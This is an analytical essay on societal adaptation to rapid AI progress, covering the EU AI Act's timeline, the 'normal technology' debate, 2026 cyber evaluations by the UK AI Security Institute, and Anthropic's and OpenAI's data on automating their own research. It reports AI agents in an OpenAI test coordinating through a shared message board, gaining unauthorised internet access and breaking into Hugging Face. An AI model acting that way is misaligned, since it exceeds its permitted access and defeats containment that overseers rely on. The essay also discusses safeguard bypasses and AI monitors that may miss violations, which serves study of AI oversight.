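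However, employers adopting software have to test it, reorganise the work around it and decide whom to dismiss, and these steps also happen at human speed. The lag between harm and response is therefore less certain for jobs than for disease. Governments can also replace lost income much faster than lost skills, provided they already have a payment system and the legal authority to use it.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

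These examples don't show when a society should intervene. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Controls on AI models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the other three.

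Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can avoid the attack by making it hard to find employees' names and addresses, and the state can discourage it with a credible threat of punishment. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can defend the files by training staff, using warning software, and letting only a few people open them. If the criminal gets in, the company can still remedy some of the damage, for instance if it has already placed false documents among the real ones.

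The same three kinds of measure apply to larger harms. To protect an election from AI-generated deception, a government can make interference a crime, support tools that show where a video came from or, in an extreme case, hold the vote again. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, though not because of AI. Remedies for an attack on the electricity grid include backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the network. Many such remedies work whatever caused the harm, which makes them useful when nobody can predict what AI will be able to do next.

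Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then carries them out and measures whether they work. Monitoring AI research would mostly speed up the first stage, but the longest delay often comes in the last. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. Even when some people know what to do, a response may fail because others don't share their understanding, because the responsible institutions lack money or skill, or because several countries must act together.

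Waiting can also make the eventual response harder. Bernardi and colleagues observe that a major disruption of the labour market could cause anger and political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Smoking policy could recover from decades of delay, though the delay killed many people, but a government that has lost public support may be unable to organise a recovery at all.

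The time institutions have to adapt depends partly on how quickly a capability spreads from its first developer. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed ones by four months. If the government first learns of a capability when a company releases it publicly, defenders have roughly four months before attackers can run similar models without restrictions. Information about internal use would give them more time. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company starts with a few users and gradually widens access.

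### The EU AI Act against the clock

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test because the Union started early. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and it took effect in August 2024. Its most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. An amendment has now moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the amendment's entry into force in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

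The table lists these dates alongside METR's time horizons for four models. The horizons are for a 50 per cent success rate, so they are much longer than those for 80 per cent.

| Date | EU AI Act | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | GPT-4: 3.5 minutes |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | |
| February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1 hour |
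| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5: 3 hours 34 minutes |
| March 2026 | Legislators consider postponing the high-risk duties | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours |
| July 2026 | Postponement takes effect | |
| December 2027 | First high-risk duties apply | |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products apply | |

The horizon grew more than 270-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. The first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, and the postponement accounts for 16 months of that. If horizons doubled every four months, which is slower than METR's estimate for the period since 2024, they would grow another 16-fold in those 16 months.

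METR's numbers need several qualifications. A model fails half the tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. The first three values come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. A correction to its method in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had not produced longer tasks in time for Claude Mythos Preview, so the figure for that model is only a lower bound.

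The two columns also measure different things. The Act regulates many uses of older and simpler AI, and an existing hiring system does not become more dangerous because another model can complete a longer programming task. Legislators also chose to postpone duties they had already passed, so not all of the delay shows that they cannot act faster.

Even so, a new law of this kind would come too late if lawmakers waited for a warning before proposing it. In the growth calculation, research reaches ten times its present pace about 17 months after full automation. The European Union took 40 months to get from a proposal to a law in force, and the law's duties applied only after that. An agency that already had the legal power to act could move much faster. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators used their existing authority to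 introduce automatic trading halts.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they reject the idea that it will advance too fast for society to adapt.

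Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of better AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision of a person or firm to use them, and their spread through society. After a sudden advance in methods, the other stages still have to happen, and each has its own speed limit. Both benefit and harm come mainly from use, so they think the pace of AI research is a poor guide to how fast society will have to adapt.

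Safety concerns limit how quickly institutions can adopt AI. A review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime, found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors already suspected. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

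Organisations are another limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little visible difference to productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern beginning with AI. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and predate most use of coding agents.

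A third limit is that AI systems must often learn from the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers must test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes can kill. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm.

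Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster AI research would not remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI systems. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that their forecast assumes continued rapid progress in capabilities, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view of the forecast. In June 2026 they still described AI on the newsletter's front page as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

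They therefore recommend resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage from shocks nobody can predict in detail. This includes stronger computer security, better technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for the free press. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their open release. They consider such rules hard to enforce, since the knowledge needed is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Even if the rules worked, they argue, a few companies would control the technology and many products would depend on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all.

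Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies much more strongly to licences and bans than to reporting requirements, which restrict companies far less.

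### Which premises the two sides dispute

Both sides assume that institutions adapt slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society cannot respond in time, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slowness also keeps businesses and public bodies from adopting dangerous technology quickly. Which effect is stronger depends on how many people have to change their behaviour before harm occurs.

Mass unemployment requires many employers to reorganise their work, so the history of electricity is a good reason to expect that change to be gradual. A biological attack requires only one group, and a seizure of power might need only a few people in control of the best systems. Slow adoption gives little protection in these cases and may make things worse, because an attacker has to adopt a new tool once, while thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments have to adopt the defence. Narayanan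 and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to use AI, but their account of diffusion suggests that many will be late. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition between armed states is one of the main dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

An event in July 2026 challenges the claim that harm comes from use rather than development. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents set up a shared message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents on tests is a form of use, and that better containment would have stopped them. But this happened without the usual delays of product development and customer adoption, so nobody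 outside OpenAI had a chance to adapt first.

The companies that build AI are also an exception to slow diffusion. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems now produce most of the code inside these companies, which was not true even a year earlier. This supports the idea that AI research could speed up well before the rest of the economy does. It is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt AI, because less of their work is digital and few of their staff are experts in AI.

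The two sides also disagree about whether more capable AI could overcome the outside limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such AI to make better use of old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design robots to do physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much valuable knowledge can come only from experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will and should refuse to run those experiments faster just because AI could. No evidence settles the question, because no AI system yet has the abilities that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

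Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, replied to the essay. According to AI as Normal Technology, he saw self-improving AI as the central disagreement and was surprised that the essay barely discussed it. He also argued that AI could far exceed human abilities because evolution had no reason to bring them near their possible maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities come from their tools as much as their brains, and that AI is one of those tools. Their argument holds as long as people can still understand and direct what the tool does. If the oversight gap in AI research grew too wide, comparing AI with people using AI would be much less useful.

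The disagreement matters less for monitoring than for stronger measures. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reports of harmful incidents and early warning systems, because these would help whichever side is right. They would resist many of the limits on research that Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare. They would also monitor different things, starting with how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. They concede that regulation would be harder if adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene in time, but in 2025 they had seen no example of this. Adoption figures would give useful warning of trouble in the labour market, but they would have given no warning of the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a company's own tests.

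## Cyber capabilities in 2026: how defenders coped with fast progress

In 2026, AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks, and defenders had only months to respond. Progress was far slower than in an intelligence explosion, so the year is only a partial test of how well society could adapt to one. Cybersecurity is also a favourable field for adapting, because governments were already measuring AI's abilities there and defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers.

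### Tasks that became too easy to measure progress

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. One of its measures is a time horizon like METR's, at an 80 per cent success rate. The tasks are short and self-contained, and each requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

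In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The 4.7-month figure is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on general software tasks.

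Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. The tests had become too easy to settle the question. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what new models can do.

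The share of tasks that models solve also rose steeply. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's technology department (DSIT), says models succeeded on under 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them.

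### From a vulnerable network to a hardened one

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but taking over a company's network requires dozens of steps. AISI therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can score partial progress.

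Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second range that no model had completed before.

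These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

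On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 worth of tokens.

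Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A set-up error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to work to reach, though they still had no passwords. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice and stop an intruder, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. But the NCSC noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. It said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

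An outside test in September had been more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible because Zero Energy lacked some of the defences of a well-protected company.

AISI tests leading models before their release, and it raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout 2026. Progress still exceeded those forecasts, according to an AISI statement in CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. This matters for the wider case for monitoring because good access to current models did not enable AISI to predict the next ones.

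### Staged access to the most capable models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. The project was meant to secure critical software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI values it at more than $100 million.

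Anthropic's restriction could delay the spread of its own model, but not of the capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Infosecge's security blog post *The AI cyber race* (2026) reports that on 7 May OpenAI widened access to a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but only for vetted security professionals. By July, four publicly available models had completed The Last Ones in tests with their safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

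OpenAI mainly restricted what most customers could do with GPT-6 Astra. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI later concluded that Astra met this threshold. It began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

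This approach lets many people use a model for other work, but it depends on safeguards that attackers cannot get around. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the time its testers needed to find a general way to bypass a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The extra time would stop a casual user more reliably than a criminal group willing to spend a week on the problem.

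### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading company and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the idea as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands indefinitely. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she expects such restrictions to fail because reproducing a given capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner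 warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive at once.

In cybersecurity, the buffer usually ends when an open-weight (downloadable) model catches up, because users can remove its safeguards and no company can monitor how they use it. To estimate the lag, AISI matched two leading open-weight models with older closed models that performed about equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on the simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

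Other evaluators broadly agree, though results depend on the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a model released six months earlier. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes two security companies' tests in which it matched the leading American models. Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 17 steps, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On a harder test of exploiting flaws in a web browser, it scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent.

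AISI's doubling time makes it possible to estimate how much capability leading models gain during the buffer. Suppose that a leading model's time horizon is one hour. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months and an open-weight model takes 4 to 7 months to reach the same hour, the leading models will by then have reached:

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 hours to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8 hours

If progress doubles in speed, the result depends on whether open-weight developers speed up too:

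| | Pace since late 2024 | Twice as fast, lag unchanged | Twice as fast, lag halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.35 months | 2.35 months |
| Time to prepare | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Leading models' horizon when open models reach one hour | 1.8 to 2.8 hours | 3.3 to 7.9 hours | 1.8 to 2.8 hours |

If the lag between leading and open models stays the same, doubling the speed of progress squares the factor by which capability grows during the lag. Defenders who can use the leading models then have a larger advantage over attackers with open ones, but anyone who steals a leading model or gets around its safeguards also gains more. If the lag halves as the speed doubles, the gap in capability stays the same, but defenders have half as much time. The change from 2025 to 2026 was more like the second case, since the lag shrank by about a third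 while progress sped up.

Part of the buffer can also pass before defenders know how serious the threat is. The NCSC now expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, so open-weight models would match it between January and March. At least half of the lag had passed when AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. OpenAI issued a warning in August, but defenders could not tell from it how the model would perform against a protected network.

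### Organisations that fix flaws slowly

A few months' warning helps only organisations that can act in that time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations can't. They contrast large technology companies, which invest heavily in security, with "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have more profitable targets.

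AI weakens this protection by making each additional attack cheaper and letting less skilled people attempt one. It also shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it, so an organisation that reached today's best standard might still be too slow. Murphy and Stone expect a wave of attacks to create a shortage of security experts, which would be a problem for managers who decide, perhaps reasonably, to spend more only after an attack.

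A British government survey published in 2025 found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that the agency's advice was not new, only more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The survey is a baseline from before the models of 2026, and only a comparable survey from after April 2026 could show whether the warnings made businesses install updates faster.

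Older cases show that defenders can lose months in applying fixes and detecting intrusions. In 2017, the WannaCry attack locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. That year, the American credit agency Equifax responded to an official warning within days but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million people. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not finished the work.

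Four to seven months is plenty of time to install an update, but it is too short for an organisation that must first find forgotten machines, replace software that nobody maintains and hire people to do both. If cyber progress became ten times as fast and the lag shrank in proportion, defenders would have 12 to 21 days. Most British businesses in the survey had no policy of installing even routine updates within two weeks.

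### Defence at the speed of AI

The opposing view is that faster progress need not favour attackers, because defenders can also work at AI speed. Paul Chichester of the NCSC says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that government teams are using leading models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. If defenders get each new model first, they can search their own software for flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Some therefore argue that the best available defence only has to beat the previous generation of attack. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort to prepare.

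Defenders also have lasting advantages. A 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone discuss, explains why more investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so a partial search leaves many openings. But software that doesn't change contains a limited number of flaws, and a thorough enough search could find them all. AI could make such searches cheap. It could also check new code before anyone uses it, and keep an inventory of software, which would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. Murphy and Stone agree that AI should help defenders considerably in the long run, though real software keeps changing and each change can add new flaws.

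There is disagreement about how soon ordinary organisations will benefit. Software makers already fix most flaws before the deadline for publishing them. Google's security researchers reported that makers did so for about 97 per cent of the previously unknown flaws the researchers found. The delay comes afterwards, when thousands of customers have to install the fix without disrupting their work. Products that contain other companies' software take even longer to fix. After the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, some makers of industrial equipment needed weeks to pass on the fix, and others had gone out of business and never did.

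Defence can therefore keep pace with AI where one company both writes the fix and installs it for everyone, as with many online services and automatic updates. It is much slower where each hospital or factory has to change its own systems. Large public projects are slow too. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Five years is at least eight times as long as the adaptation buffer, based on the lag AISI measured in July.

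### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe, and sceptics took this as evidence that the warnings about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. Later in the year, an AI-powered hack disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to a December report in Engadget. Google also stopped what Expert Insights calls the first attack campaign to use a previously unknown flaw that AI had helped to exploit.

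It is hard to say why the damage was not worse, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been freely available in April. Restricted access, safeguards and early fixes may have prevented attacks, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, as the view of AI as a normal technology would predict. The buffer for the Astra models had not ended by December, so the most important test, public release of the most capable systems of 2026, had not yet happened. Delaying public access also does not protect against incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face.

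Other fields may have a harder time adapting, because vaccines and retraining cannot reach people as quickly as a software update can. Cybersecurity also had a public institute with years of test results before the sharpest advances.

Those results show what finished models can do but little about how the companies built them. The jump in April could have come from new human ideas, more compute or AI systems that did part of the research. Telling these explanations apart requires figures from inside the companies.

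## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about automating their own research

Outsiders learn about the automation of AI research mainly from the companies doing it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released figures on their own research. The figures show that AI systems do much of the daily work, but not how much faster progress has become as a result.

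In November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence behind it.

### Anthropic's automation scale

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a six-level scale that Epoch AI developed. At the lowest automation level, AL0, people do all the work. At AL3, "collaborates", an AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

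Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, which reports on an index Anthropic published on 17 September. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26 per cent that Claude led. In the rest of that group, about two thirds of all the work, a person still directed Claude closely. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to March, but *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which both report on Anthropic's post, give February.

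Anthropic's report that Claude drives over 25% of its research and development is better evidence of a change in how people work than of faster research. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks without speeding up research if people took as long to check the results as they once took to do the work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, drew a stronger conclusion, calling the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

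Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to rate the tasks. Work that leaves few written traces is hard to capture this way. A model might rate a task as AI-led because Claude wrote most of the record, even if the decisive idea came from two researchers talking over lunch. If this bias stayed constant, it would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the rise since February.

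The percentage also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Suppose a team has a hundred tasks, ten large experiments and ninety small fixes, and spends half its time on each group. If AI leads 26 of the fixes, it leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only about 14 per cent of the work measured in hours.

The share of tasks above a cut-off can also rise much faster than the underlying ability. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude, or in how the staff used it, would have raised them to AL4 within months. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. It is also unsafe to assume that the share will keep rising to 100 per cent, because the remaining tasks may be much harder to hand over to Claude.

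### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

Anthropic also reported that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000.

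A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards, so it can catch behaviour that develops slowly or involves several agents. According to Mint, the system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

The blocking rate may be low because the agents rarely do anything dangerous or because the monitor misses much of what they do. To find out which, Anthropic would have to plant known violations among the agents' actions and count how many the monitor caught. The figures do show that Anthropic's oversight now consists mostly of AI systems checking other AI systems.

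People approve the final results at AL4, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the definition of "leads" does not require them to understand what they approve. A company could move more of its work to AL4 while its staff understood less of it, and the index would record only the increase in automation.

Anthropic reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI systems used for their own research. A single week may not be typical. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research can take a lot of staff time while using less computing power than training a leading model.

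### Code share and the time people spend reviewing

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its production codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in early 2025.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explained that the company turned to internal data because CORE-Bench, a public test, doesn't show how much a model speeds up a company's own research. The test requires a model to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later, but it only measures how well they reproduce finished work under test conditions.

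The share of code written by AI is not a good measure of how much research has been automated. A ten-line change to a training method can matter more than ten thousand lines of software for displaying results. An AI system may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. That code may be useful, but it raises the AI share without replacing any work that people did before.

The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that a typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* quotes the company's concession that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

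Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less than eightfold. If coding takes a third of a project's time and everything else stays the same, coding eight times as fast would shorten the project to 71 per cent of its original length, so work would proceed about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, work would proceed only 1.5 times as fast.

The other two thirds may also grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A company can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits* quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models carry out. His account may not be typical,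 but it shows how a company could gain speed by widening the oversight gap.

Other companies' descriptions are too vague to compare with Anthropic's numbers. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. Google reports that almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas involves AI "to different degrees depending on the task". On Epoch AI's scale, that could mean anything from AL1 to AL4.

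### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It reported reaching that goal in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. By OpenAI's definition, the intern completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

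The definition sets no success rate, so it could cover a system that completes a three-day task once in ten attempts as well as one that almost never fails. This gave OpenAI considerable freedom to decide when it had met the goal.

OpenAI reports that the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. These figures include people who build research infrastructure or manage projects, because OpenAI calls everyone in the organisation a researcher.

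By then the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is nearly 25 hours of agent time, equivalent to one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, not their output. An agent can spend eight hours on an approach that fails, and several agents can work on the same problem in parallel. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the number shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

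OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, using categories from Epoch AI that run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and the agents have since taken on much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output, but it might have been small even if agents had chosen every experiment, because a plan takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out.

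Some of the evidence comes from people's behaviour rather than the agents' output. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its compute also grew considerably over that period, so some of the extra experiments might have happened without agents.

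### How often the agents succeed

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' sessions with agents by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the definition of the intern includes longer tasks than these.

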